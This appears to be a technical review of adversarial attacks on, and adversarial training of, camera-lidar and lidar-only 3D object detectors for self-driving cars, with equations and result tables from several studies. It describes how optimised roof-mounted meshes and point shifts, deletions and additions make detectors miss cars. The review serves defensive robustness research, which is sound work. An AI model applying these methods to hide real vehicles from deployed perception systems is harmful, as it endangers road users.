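# Adversarial training of camera–lidar 3D object detectors for driving

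## How camera–lidar detectors work and what adversarial training does to them

A camera–lidar 3D object detector is a neural network that finds road users for a self-driving car. It takes camera images and readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It outputs a list of 3D boxes, each with a position, a size, a heading, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Engineers call it a fusion detector because it combines data from both sensors. The image branch and the lidar branch each process one sensor's data before the network combines them.

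Small, deliberate changes to the input, called adversarial perturbations, can make these detectors fail, as they can other neural networks. Researchers have fooled fusion detectors this way despite the second sensor. In adversarial training, the standard defence, developers perturb the training data to increase the network's error, then train the network to give the right answer anyway. The usual worry is that this reduces clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unperturbed data.

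### What the two sensors record

A camera records colour and brightness on a dense grid of pixels. This helps tell a cyclist from a signpost, but pixels don't record distance, so it is hard to locate the cyclist in space from an image alone. A lidar measures 3D positions accurately but gives little information about what an object is, as Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) point out in *nuScenes*. It sends out laser pulses and records the points where they bounce off something. Together these points form the point cloud. Each point has x, y and z coordinates and a reflectance, which is the strength of the returning light.

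The sensor's beams and rotation fix the direction of every pulse, and the lidar measures the range along that direction, √(x² + y² + z²). A real lidar can therefore report a wrong distance, but not a point in a direction where it never fired. Some of the attacks below violate this constraint.

Point clouds are also sparse. The lidar on the nuScenes cars has 32 beams, turns 20 times a second, reaches 70 metres and is accurate to about 2 centimetres. Caesar and colleagues counted up to 12,000 points on an object 3 metres away and up to 100 on one at 80 metres. Cameras supply roughly ten times as many measurements as lidar, according to *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017), and they help most with small or distant objects.

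### How a point cloud enters a network

Image networks take a dense, regular grid as input, but a point cloud is an unordered list whose length changes between sweeps. Designers have found several ways to handle this difference.

The most direct way to process a lidar cloud is to feed the raw points into the network. PointNet, a 2017 architecture, learns features for each point and pools them in a way that does not depend on the order of the points. Zhou and Tuzel note that PointNet's developers trained it on about 1,000 points, whereas a typical lidar cloud has about 100,000, which requires a lot of computation.

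The detector VoxelNet divides space into small boxes called voxels. To detect cars, it uses voxels 0.4 metres high, 0.2 metres wide and 0.2 metres long. A small learned network summarises up to 35 lidar points in each voxel. More than 90% of the voxels are typically empty.

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) divided the ground into squares 0.16 metres across and treated everything above each square as one pillar, without dividing it by height. A sweep fills 6,000 to 9,000 pillars and leaves about 97% empty. The learned summaries of the pillars form a flat grid seen from above, called a bird's-eye view (BEV), which an ordinary 2D image network can process. PointPillars processed 62 sweeps a second, compared with 4.4 for VoxelNet. Older detectors also used BEV grids but filled the cells with hand-written statistics, such as the height of the tallest point.

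A depth map takes the camera's viewpoint instead. The software projects each lidar point onto the image plane and writes its distance into the pixel where it lands. Most pixels receive no point, so Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, filled the gaps from the nearest measurement and added a second channel recording how far each pixel was from that measurement. The resulting map lines up with the photograph pixel by pixel. Its drawback is that neighbouring pixels may show surfaces many metres apart.

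These choices matter for robustness because they determine how a small shift in a point changes the detector's input. On a BEV grid with cells 10 centimetres wide, a 10-centimetre shift moves the point into the next cell. In a depth map, the same shift may leave the point in the same pixel and change its depth value only slightly.

### One car through a fusion detector

*Joint 3D Proposal Generation and Object Detection from View Aggregation* (Ku, Mozifian and colleagues, 2017) introduced AVOD, a good detector to follow step by step because the adversarial experiments also use it. Suppose a car 3.9 metres long and 1.6 metres wide is some way ahead.

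AVOD first turns the point cloud into a BEV grid that covers 40 metres to either side and 70 metres forward, in cells of 0.1 metres. A car takes up about 39 by 16 cells. Each cell holds six numbers. Five are the heights of the highest points in five horizontal slices between the ground and 2.5 metres. The sixth is the point density, min(1, log(N + 1)/log 16) for N points, which reaches its maximum of 1 at 15 points.

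Two feature extractors of the same design then process the grid and the photograph separately. Each shrinks its input eightfold in each dimension while extracting patterns, then restores the original resolution. Without this restoration, small objects would be lost, because a pedestrian covers only about 8 by 6 grid cells, which shrink to less than one.

AVOD next generates candidates by placing template boxes, called anchors, every half metre across the ground. It discards those that contain no lidar points, which leaves 80,000 to 100,000. A car with no lidar returns is lost at this stage, even if it is clearly visible in the photograph. The network projects each remaining anchor onto both feature maps, cuts out the matching region from each, resizes both cut-outs to 3 by 3 and averages them number by number. It uses the average to compute a score for "object or background" and a correction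 to the box. Many anchors fall on the same car, so a filtering step called non-maximum suppression keeps only the highest-scoring box in each overlapping group.

For cars, AVOD sends 300 proposals to a second stage. There it takes larger, 7-by-7 crops of each sensor's features, averages the two sensors' crops again, and passes the result through three more layers that output the final box, its heading and its class. A last round of suppression removes overlapping boxes, ideally leaving one around the car.

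The averaging deserves attention. It gives each sensor's features the same fixed weight in every scene, whatever has happened to either sensor.

### Early fusion, late fusion and projection into 3D

Detectors differ in where they combine camera and lidar data, and papers are inconsistent in what they call these designs. Wang and colleagues built two versions of YOLOv4, an image detector from 2020, that both predict 2D boxes in the image rather than 3D boxes. Their early-fusion version stacks the three colour channels and the two lidar channels into one five-channel input. Their late-fusion version runs a separate feature extractor for each sensor and joins the features just before the layers that predict boxes.

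*All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) defines late fusion differently, as combining the final decisions of two complete detectors. *MLF-4DRCNet* (2025), a paper on radar–camera fusion, uses the same definition. Under it, Wang and colleagues' late fusion and AVOD both belong in the middle category, where features are combined. The difference matters when reading claims about the robustness of "late fusion", because an attack on combined features can corrupt a shared representation, while two complete detectors still produce separate outputs.

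Many newer designs carry image features into 3D space before combining them with lidar features. One way is to project each lidar point into the image and attach the image features found there. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) object in *BEVFusion* that with a 32-beam lidar, only about 5% of image features match a lidar point, and the detector discards the rest. BEVFusion instead predicts how likely each image feature is to lie at each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres. It spreads the feature along the camera's line of sight in those proportions, which produces about 2 million feature points per frame with six cameras, and then sums the points in each cell of the BEV grid. The lidar features are already on the same grid, so the network can stack the two sets and process them together.

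Projecting image features into 3D can turn an error in the image into an error about a place on the road, which cannot happen in a purely 2D detector. MMF, a detector from 2019, also uses this kind of projection. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) used MMF for their attack and defence in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*.

### How researchers score detections

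Most benchmarks judge whether a predicted box is correct by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the overlap of the two boxes divided by the total area or volume they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. A common threshold for cars is 0.7, which allows only small position errors. Seen from above, a correctly sized box around the car in the example falls below 0.7 if it is off by more than about 28 centimetres sideways or 69 centimetres lengthwise.

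A missed detection is a real object with no matching box. A false detection is a box with no matching object. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects found. Accepting boxes of lower confidence raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision (AP) condenses the whole trade-off into one number, which Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, write as

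$$AP = 100\int_0^1 \max\{p(r') \mid r' \ge r\}\,dr,$$

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. For each level of recall the formula takes the best precision available at that level or above. Averaging AP over classes gives mAP. Some papers report both on a scale from 0 to 1.

Three public datasets supply most of the results:

| Dataset | Where and what | Lidar points per frame | What counts as a match in 3D |
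|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (2012) | Karlsruhe; 7,481 training and 7,518 test samples | about 120,000 | box overlap |
| Waymo Open Dataset (2019) | San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View; 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds | about 177,000 | IoU for road users |
| nuScenes (2019) | Boston and Singapore; 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds | about 34,000 | distance between box centres |

The KITTI sample counts come from cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation*, the benchmark's official page, and the point counts come from Sun and colleagues. The datasets use different rules for matching boxes, shown in the last column, which is one reason not to compare scores across them. Caesar and colleagues chose centre distance for nuScenes because a slightly misplaced box around a pedestrian can have an IoU of zero. They average scores over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, so a car box half a metre off to the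 side still earns credit there, but it counts as a miss at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

Adding cameras to a lidar detector improves accuracy modestly on clean nuScenes data. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) lists test scores of 65.5 mAP for a lidar-only version of the detector TransFusion and 68.9 for the full version with cameras. The camera-only detector BEVDet scores 42.2. The paper's own fusion detector, which runs a camera decoder, a lidar decoder and a fused decoder side by side and chooses among them for each candidate object, reaches 72.5. The main adversarial-training experiments use AVOD, MMF and YOLOv4 variants, which are several years older than the SARFusion detector.

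Wang and colleagues also use average precision to measure an attack, by how far it falls. Tu and colleagues instead report three attack success rates. The missed-detection rate is the share of vehicles that the detector found before the attack and no longer finds after it, where "found" requires an IoU above 0.7. The false-detection rate is the share of attacks that create at least one new box with an IoU below 0.3 against every real object and no overlap with any detection made before the attack. The overall rate counts attacks that achieve either. Under these rules, a car counts as missed if the attack shifts its box enough to lower the IoU to 0.5, even though a planner would still have an obstacle in roughly the right place.

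### What an attacker can change

A threat model states what an attacker knows and what the attacker can alter. Attacks on fusion detectors mostly take one of three forms.

With pixel changes, the attacker adds a small amount to the image's colour values, up to a fixed limit called the perturbation budget. To do this, the attacker needs access to the data after the camera has recorded it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classes such attacks as digital and cites one that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. Physical attacks alter the scene instead, for example with stickers on a road sign.

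Point shifts similarly let every lidar point move by up to some distance. This overstates what an attacker could do with lasers, so it is best treated as a stress test of the network. Tu and colleagues object that a lidar with fixed firing angles could never return arbitrarily shifted points. Attackers can inject false returns by firing their own pulses at the sensor, but *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), reports that they can inject only a few points, within narrow angles, and have great difficulty faking an object within 5 metres of a modern sensor.

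An inserted object is a real or simulated object placed in the scene. Researchers represent it as an adversarial mesh, a 3D surface whose shape, and sometimes colour, they optimise until the detector makes an error. Tu and colleagues placed theirs on a car's roof and simulated how it would appear to both sensors. This keeps the camera and lidar inputs consistent, which separate attacks on pixels and points do not guarantee. The attack is constrained by a limit on the object's size.

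A threat model also covers what the attacker knows about the network. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how each input value affects the error. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists three options for a black-box attacker, who doesn't have the weights. The attacker can craft a perturbation on a different network and hope that it transfers, query the target and read its confidence scores, or query it and read only its decisions. Adversarial training normally uses white-box attacks because the developers have the weights and white-box perturbations are stronger.

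Zhang and colleagues stress that an error in one component harms the vehicle only if it persists through sensor fusion, tracking over several frames, and planning. The training experiments measure only detection, so they don't show whether these attacks would cause a crash.

### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* error small. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, written out for one camera and one lidar:

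$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta_I,\,\delta_L} L\big(f(x_I + m_I\odot\delta_I,\; x_L + m_L\odot\delta_L;\;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_I\|_\infty \le \epsilon,\qquad \|\delta_L\|_\infty \le \gamma .$$

Here x_I is the image, x_L is the point cloud, y is the set of true boxes, and f is the detector with weights θ. The loss L grows as the predictions get worse. The perturbations are δ_I for the image and δ_L for the points. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who picks the most damaging perturbation allowed. The outer minimum represents the developer, who picks weights that keep the average loss under this attack as low as possible. The expectation E denotes that average over the training data.

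Each sensor has its own budget. The subscript ∞ means the limit applies to every value separately, so no colour value may change by more than ε and no point coordinate by more than γ. Setting γ to zero gives single-sensor training on the camera, setting ε to zero gives single-sensor training on the lidar, and setting both above zero gives joint training.

The masks m_I and m_L determine where the attacker may perturb the input. A mask of all ones allows changes anywhere. A mask that is one inside the boxes around cars and zero elsewhere limits the perturbation to the cars, which is closer to what someone could do by painting or decorating a vehicle. Wang and colleagues trained with both kinds.

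The same scheme applies to an inserted object, but the attacker chooses the corners and colours of the object's mesh, and the simulation generates the perturbed image and point cloud.

### One training step and its cost

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of this size, so every practical method approximates it. A typical step of joint training runs as follows:

1. The program draws a few scenes with their true boxes and adds a small random perturbation, within budget, to the pixels and the points.
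2. It runs the detector and computes the loss.
3. It works backwards through the network to the *inputs*, which shows for each colour value and each coordinate whether an increase would raise or lower the loss.
4. It moves every value in the direction that raises the loss and cuts back anything that exceeds the budget or lies outside the mask.
5. It runs the detector on the perturbed scenes, works backwards to the *weights*, and adjusts them to lower the loss.

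Steps 2 to 4 are the attack. Ordinary training consists of only the first step, without the perturbation, and the last. The attack is harder for lidar because the backward calculation has to pass through the conversion of points into a grid or depth map. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the depth map after each shift, using a nearest-neighbour search that gradients can flow through.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) performs the attack once, with the largest step the budget allows:

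$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every value moves by the full ε. Each weight update needs one additional forward and backward pass, which roughly doubles the computation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes T smaller steps of size α and returns to the permitted range after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big),$$

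where Π is the operation that cuts the perturbation back to the budget. Recomputing the direction along the way finds more damaging perturbations, and Yan and Yin call PGD the de facto effective gradient attack in practice. It is also expensive. Ten steps mean ten extra passes for each update, or about eleven times the work of ordinary training.

"Free" adversarial training keeps the previous perturbation and improves it a little further as the weights change, instead of starting a new attack for every update. In the basic version, a single backward pass computes the gradients for both the weights and the input, hence the name. Tu and colleagues needed a similar approach because their attack simulates a mesh in two sensors, and building a strong one from scratch at every step would have been too slow. They kept one mesh throughout and updated it five times for each update of the detector,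 which takes less computation than a fresh attack but still adds some to training.

If a faster approximation of the attack is too weak, the network may learn to withstand only the weak perturbations used in training. Testing with a stronger attack than the one used for training can reveal this problem. Wang and colleagues trained with a fast version of FGSM that starts from a random point, then tested with the stronger PGD.

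### Why metres and pixel intensities do not compare

In their YOLOv4 experiments, Wang and colleagues set ε to 2 for the image and γ to 0.3 metres for the lidar. Neither attack can be called the larger because, as they note, the two kinds of perturbation are not directly comparable.

The image and lidar budgets are hard to compare, although the lidar budget looks much larger by everyday measures. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change of 2 in a colour value is below one per cent and practically invisible. A shift of 0.3 metres is fifteen times the 2-centimetre accuracy of the nuScenes lidar. Because this limit applies to each coordinate, a point that moves by the full amount in all three directions travels about 52 centimetres, roughly a third of the width of a car. However, an image attacker can adjust millions of colour values together, while a lidar attacker has far fewer points to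 move. Visibility to people is also not enough to compare the budgets, because drivers do not look at point clouds.

Wang and colleagues test each sensor over a range of budgets, which shows how quickly a detector degrades as either attack grows, but not which budgets are equivalent across the two sensors. A finding that one branch is "more vulnerable" therefore holds for a particular pair of budgets, and a different pair could reverse it. Joint training results also need to be read with the budgets in mind, because the choice of ε and γ affects how much of the training pressure falls on each branch.

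## Adversarial training of detectors that use lidar alone

The effect of adversarial training on lidar processing is easier to isolate in a detector without a camera, because no second sensor can make up for a corrupted point cloud. Most of the evidence comes from two studies, one of attacks that place objects on car roofs and one of attacks that move, delete and add individual points.

### Hiding a car with an object on its roof

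Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, looked for a single object that would hide almost any car from a lidar detector. They put it on the car's roof because people carry furniture, canoes and bicycles there, and because other vehicles rarely block the view of it. They optimised only the object's shape. The attack on MMF a year later added a texture for the camera.

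The simulation program first locates each car's roof. A lidar scan of a car is incomplete, so the program fits a full 3D model to it. The researchers compressed a library of car models into a few adjustable numbers. For each car in the KITTI dataset, the program adjusts these numbers until the model's surface passes as close as possible to the recorded points. It treats the top 20 centimetres of the fitted model as the roof, places the mesh at the roof's centre, and turns the mesh to match the car's heading.

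The next step, ray casting, calculates which points a real lidar would record on the mesh. A ray is the straight path of one laser pulse. The program takes rays near the mesh, at the same angular spacing as KITTI's 64-beam sensor, and adds a point to the recorded cloud wherever a ray meets one of the mesh's triangular faces. Every new point therefore lies in a direction the sensor fires, which free point shifts do not guarantee. Each point's position depends smoothly on the corners of the triangle it lies on, so gradients can pass from the detector's output back to the shape of the mesh.

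The mesh started as a rounded blob with 162 corners, extending 0.7 metres from its centre horizontally and 0.5 metres vertically. The optimiser could move each corner within those limits and slide the whole object up to 10 centimetres horizontally. A smoothness penalty discouraged spikes. The main quantity to minimise was

$$L_{adv} = -\sum_{(y,s)} \mathrm{IoU}(y^*, y)\,\log(1-s),$$

where y* is the true box and the sum runs over every predicted box y whose confidence s and whose IoU with y* both exceed 0.1. Each term shrinks as the confidence falls, and the best-fitting boxes count most. The attack has to suppress all of these boxes, because a single survivor is enough to detect the car. The researchers optimised one mesh over all the cars in the training data so that it would also work on new ones.

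In some detectors, gradients cannot reach the mesh. PIXOR, a 2018 detector that predicts boxes in bird's-eye view, marks each voxel as occupied or empty, so a tiny shift of a point usually leaves the voxels unchanged and the gradient is zero. Tu and colleagues attacked such detectors with a genetic algorithm, which keeps 16 candidate meshes, scores them by querying the detector, and combines and mutates the better ones. On a variant of PIXOR that does pass gradients, this black-box search worked about as well as the white-box attack.

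The mesh hid 77.3% of the cars that PIXOR had detected without it. The rate was 57.5% for PointPillars and 32.3% for PointRCNN, a 2019 detector that processes raw points. Tu and colleagues suspect that PointRCNN resisted the attack better because it proposes a box from every point, which leaves too many boxes to suppress on a nearby car. Consistent with this, the attack almost never worked close to the sensor and succeeded more often as distance increased and the points became sparser.

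### Random meshes and adversarial meshes as training data

The detectors may have failed partly because roof cargo is rare in the training data. The first defence addresses this without using any attack. In every training scene, the program picks one car with at least ten lidar points and puts a random object on its roof. To make the object, it scatters 50 to 200 points, joins them into a solid made of tetrahedra, removes up to 300 tetrahedra from the outside without splitting the solid, and keeps the outer surface.

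The second defence is adversarial training. To save computation, the researchers alternated one update of the mesh with one update of the detector. Every 30 steps they replaced the mesh with a new random one, so the detector trained on many shapes, but no mesh received more than about 30 updates.

Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR with each defence and then optimised a new mesh against the retrained detector, which is a fairer test than reusing the old mesh. They also attacked with everyday objects, moving the corners of each 3D model by at most 3 centimetres. A separate classifier still labelled more than 92% of these objects correctly. All figures below are percentages of detected cars that the attack hid, except in the last row.

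| Object on the roof | Ordinary training | Random meshes | Adversarial meshes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free shape | 77.3 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| Couch | 68.6 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| Canoe | 59.5 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| Table | 48.0 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| Cabinet | 54.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Chair | 23.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Bicycle | 32.4 | 14.0 | 11.4 |
| None (clean AP) | 74.37 | 74.92 | 73.97 |

Most of the improvement came from training on random meshes, which cut the success rate of the free-shape attack by 63 percentage points. Adversarial training cut it by less than four more. Much of the original weakness therefore came from a lack of training examples with objects on roofs. An unmodified couch on the roof hid 23.3% of cars from the undefended PIXOR.

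On clean data, adversarial training lowered AP by 0.4 points and the random-mesh defence raised it by 0.55, differences small enough to come from chance variation between training runs. With the best defence, about one car in nine was still vulnerable to the attack. Tu and colleagues thought that full adversarial training, with more computing power, might remove this remaining vulnerability. They called the work a pilot study, and it covers one detector, one class and one dataset.

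### The 2025 re-examination of roof attacks

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, rebuilt the roof attack and tried it on PointPillars, PointRCNN and three other lidar detectors (SECOND, PV-RCNN and Voxel R-CNN). They trained no defences, but their findings affect how to interpret the earlier results.

They compared a plain sphere on the roof, a mesh optimised by the 2020 method, and meshes optimised with other losses. One of these losses multiplies each predicted box's confidence by its overlap with the true box. Their "attack success rate" is the relative fall in mAP, so it cannot be compared with the share of hidden cars in the table above. They scored each detector in bird's-eye view and in 3D.

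| Object on the roof | Fall in bird's-eye-view mAP across the five detectors | Fall in 3D mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sphere | 1–10% | 10–26% |
| Mesh from the 2020 method | 2–16% | 7–36% |
| Mesh from the overlap-times-confidence loss | 8–24% | 17–44% |

The 2020 attack is clearly not the strongest available. It lowered PV-RCNN's 3D mAP by 7%, while the unoptimised sphere lowered it by 21.5%. The 10.8% that remained after adversarial training is therefore a lower bound on PIXOR's weakness, and a mesh optimised with one of the newer losses might hide more cars.

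Measured robustness also depends on the choice of score. Tu and colleagues measured success only in bird's-eye view, where Cheng and colleagues found detectors harder to attack, probably because bird's-eye-view scores ignore errors in height. If a detector finds a car 1.5 metres tall but stretches its box upwards to include a metre of cargo, the footprint still matches perfectly, but the 3D IoU is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, which counts as a miss at a threshold of 0.7.

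The sphere results support the idea that detectors fail on unfamiliar cargo. In data from the driving simulator CARLA, the plain sphere lowered the 3D mAP of PV-RCNN by 41% and of SECOND by 47%, more than any optimised mesh did. Training on random roof objects targets this problem. Cheng and colleagues also 3D-printed one of their adversarial objects, put it on a small car and reported that it worked against a physical lidar system, though only in a small-scale test.

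### Moving, deleting and adding points

In *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) gave the attacker much more freedom than a roof object allows. They (a different group from the one behind the *SoK* survey) attacked eight detectors on KITTI and Waymo, and tried adversarial training on KITTI.

Their main attack shifts existing points. If X is the original cloud and Xᵗ the cloud after t steps, the update is

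$$X^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\left\{X^t - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla J}{\|\nabla J\|_2}\right\}, \qquad J = -L_{det} + \lambda D.$$

Lowering J raises the detection loss L_det, while the term λD penalises large total movement. After each step the program checks how far each point has strayed from its original position p:

$$\mathrm{clip}(\hat p) = \begin{cases} \hat p & \text{if } |\hat p - p| \le \epsilon,\\[2pt] p + \epsilon\,\dfrac{\hat p - p}{|\hat p - p|} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

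If a point moves more than ε from its original position, the program pulls it back to distance ε in the same direction. Each point can therefore move anywhere within a ball of radius ε, whereas the per-coordinate limit in Wang and colleagues' YOLOv4 experiments allows a cube. Zhang and colleagues used 40 steps of length ε/30, with ε between 0.5 and 10 centimetres.

The removal attack deletes up to 2% of the points over ten rounds. In each round, it removes the points whose positions affect the loss most, as measured by the size of their gradients, and then recalculates the gradients. The addition attack inserts 164 points into a KITTI scan or 500 into a Waymo scan. It places them at the most influential locations and then moves only these new points.

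Shifting points reduced mAP the most on average. On KITTI, the eight detectors kept 47% of their clean mAP when the attack shifted points by up to 10 centimetres, 62% when it removed 2% of the points, and 82% when it added points that could move up to 30 centimetres.

### Why points in one voxel share a gradient

The averages hide large differences between detectors. PointRCNN and 3DSSD, which both work on raw points, kept 14% and 19% of their mAP under the 10-centimetre shifts, while Voxel R-CNN kept 80%. Part of this gap arises because the attack works less well on voxels.

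Most voxel-based detectors start by averaging the points in each voxel. For a voxel V with N points, the network receives

$$f_V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in V} p_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_V}.$$

The right-hand side of the second equation does not depend on the point index i, so all the points in the voxel get the same gradient and move together.

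Zhang and colleagues argue that this weakens the attack because it cannot tailor the movement of each point. That explanation is incomplete, because the network receives only the average, and the most effective way to move an average is to move all the points in the same direction. The greater difficulty arises at the borders between voxels. A point that crosses a border changes which voxels are occupied, which the network also uses, but the change is abrupt, so the gradient does not reflect it. SECOND's voxels are only 5 centimetres wide, so a 10-centimetre shift can easily carry a point out of its voxel.

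Their tests on SECOND illustrate the problem:

- When the program kept every shifted point in its original voxel, SECOND retained at least 98% of its mAP.
- When the program reassigned points to voxels after the attack, some attacks *improved* detection. A 7-centimetre attack left SECOND with 103% of its clean mAP.
- When the researchers reversed the direction of the shifts, a 10-centimetre attack cut SECOND to 71%.

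If reversing an attack makes it stronger, its gradient is a poor guide to what harms the detector. Zhang and colleagues still used the reversed attack for their main results because it was stronger, but they warned that high scores under it do not prove that voxel-based detectors are robust.

Another of their experiments supports the warning. They calculated point shifts on a segmentation network, which labels individual points instead of drawing boxes, and applied them to the detectors. SECOND kept 48% of its mAP, compared with 71% under the white-box attack, which used SECOND's own weights. If the white-box attack were close to the worst case, it should have reduced mAP more than an attack designed for a different network and task.

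### Ordinary and balanced adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues first tried defences that needed less computation than adversarial training. Rotating the point cloud before detection raised PointPillars from 7% to 60% of its clean mAP when the attacker did not know about the rotation, but the figure dropped to 8% when the attack accounted for it.

They then tried adversarial training. For point shifts, they trained on perturbations of up to 5 centimetres, generated in a single step to save time. They tested with the stronger 40-step attack, which allowed shifts of up to 10 centimetres.

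Their own method, balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), uses both clean and perturbed scenes and keeps either kind from dominating. It calculates the two losses and converts them into shares with a softmax:

$$p_{clean},\,p_{adv} = \mathrm{softmax}(-L_{clean},\,-L_{adv}).$$

A larger share means that the detector currently finds that kind of scene easier. Each loss then gets the weight

$$\tilde w = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p + \zeta,$$

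with γ = 2 and ζ = 0.5, and the program rescales the two weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose the clean loss is 1 and the adversarial loss is 2. The shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and the final weights are about 0.30 and 0.70. The harder scenes get more attention, while ζ stops the weight of the easier ones from falling close to zero. The balance shifts during training as the losses change.

The table shows mAP on KITTI for clean scenes and for scenes with point shifts of up to 10 centimetres.

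| Detector | Input | Clean: ordinary | Clean: adversarial | Clean: BAFT | Attacked: ordinary | Attacked: adversarial | Attacked: BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | voxels | 69.6 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 49.3 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| Voxel R-CNN | voxels | 74.4 | 73.2 | 76.6 | 59.7 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| PDV | voxels | 75.9 | 71.7 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 87.6 | 76.6 |
| Part-A² | voxels | 74.9 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 56.2 | 83.3 | 82.1 |
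| PointPillars | pillars | 67.2 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 4.9 | 47.2 | 44.9 |
| PV-RCNN | voxels and points | 71.0 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 67.5 |
| 3DSSD | points | 71.5 | 69.9 | 71.3 | 13.6 | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| PointRCNN | points | 72.6 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 10.5 | 38.4 | 35.2 |

Averaged over the eight detectors, adversarial training raised mAP under attack from 34.5 to 63.3 and lowered clean mAP from 72.1 to 70.2. BAFT reached a slightly lower mAP under attack, 61.7, but avoided the average loss on clean data, with a clean mAP of 72.4.

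Several entries look suspect, however. After adversarial training, SECOND scored 85.0 on attacked scenes and 65.6 on clean ones. The attack made detection easier by 19 points, so the attacked score is not a measure of robustness. All four purely voxel-based detectors scored higher on attacked than on clean scenes after BAFT, and three of them did so after ordinary adversarial training. None of the other four detectors did.

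One possible explanation is that the attack uses the true boxes to calculate its shifts, so the shifts contain clues about where the objects are, and a detector could learn to use these clues during training. Researchers have found this effect, known as label leaking, in image classifiers trained on one-step attacks. The reversed attack on voxels, which does not follow a reliable gradient, may make label leaking worse. Whatever the cause, the gains for the four voxel-based detectors are weak evidence of how they would perform against a competent attacker.

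The other four rows are more credible. Adversarial training raised PointPillars' accuracy under attack from 4.9 to 47.2 and PointRCNN's from 10.5 to 38.4, while lowering their accuracy on clean data by only 2.5 and 1.7 points. PointRCNN still lost almost half its accuracy when attacked. PV-RCNN improved on both clean and attacked data.

Training helped less against missing points. When 2% of the points were removed, adversarial training raised average mAP from 45.0 to 51.2, and BAFT raised it to 51.3. A detector cannot recover information that is no longer in the scan, so smaller gains are to be expected.

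Adversarial training failed worst with attacks that add points. It roughly halved the clean mAP of 3DSSD, from 71.5 to 36.0, and of PointRCNN, from 72.6 to 36.9, and made both detectors less accurate under the attack itself. BAFT reduced the loss, with a clean mAP of 54.7 for 3DSSD and 63.1 for PointRCNN. The accuracy a detector loses on clean data therefore depends heavily on the attack used in training.

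### Do voxels, pillars or raw points resist attacks best?

Zhang and colleagues concluded from the undefended results that voxel-based detectors generally resist point shifts better than point-based ones. The exception was PointPillars, which also uses a grid but kept only 7% of its mAP under 10-centimetre shifts, the lowest of all the detectors.

They traced this weakness to how PointPillars describes each point. Besides a point's coordinates and reflectance, the network receives the point's offsets from the centre of its pillar and from the average position of the pillar's points. With neither offset, PointPillars kept 64% of its mAP. It kept 25% with only the offset from the average position, and 12% with only the offset from the pillar's centre. Changing the size of the pillars did not help.

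The scale of the numbers probably explains much of this. For a car 40 metres away, a shift of 10 centimetres changes a coordinate by 0.25%. But in a pillar 16 centimetres wide, no point is more than 8 centimetres from the centre along either horizontal axis, so the same shift can be larger than the point's offset from the centre. The offsets also differ from point to point, which gives the attack a separate gradient for each point.

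Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues appeared to reach the opposite conclusion in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (July 2026). They compared two voxel-based detectors, CenterPoint and the newer FocalFormer3D, with two pillar-based ones, PointPillars and the newer PillarNeSt. The table shows the relative fall in AP for cars.

| Detector | Grid | Shifted points, nuScenes | Added points, nuScenes | Removed points, nuScenes | Shifted points, Waymo |
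|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | voxels | 65.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% | 91.0% |
| FocalFormer3D | voxels | 38.9% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 88.5% |
| PillarNeSt | pillars | 20.2% | 32.2% | 24.6% | 18.6% |
| PointPillars | pillars | 10.0% | 85.4% | 25.9% | 9.4% |

The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. The 2022 study found voxels more robust than raw points, but the 2026 study included no detector that works on raw points. The 2026 finding that voxels are more vulnerable than pillars holds only for some attacks. When the attack added points on nuScenes, the pillar-based detectors lost far more accuracy on cars than the voxel-based ones.

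The results for PointPillars contradict each other. On Waymo, the 2022 attack reduced its mAP from 57.0 to 2.8, a fall of 95%. The 2026 attack, which also shifted points on Waymo, reduced its AP for cars by 9.4%. The clean scores were similar, at 57.0 and 58.4 mAP. The dataset therefore cannot explain the difference, which most likely comes from the attacks.

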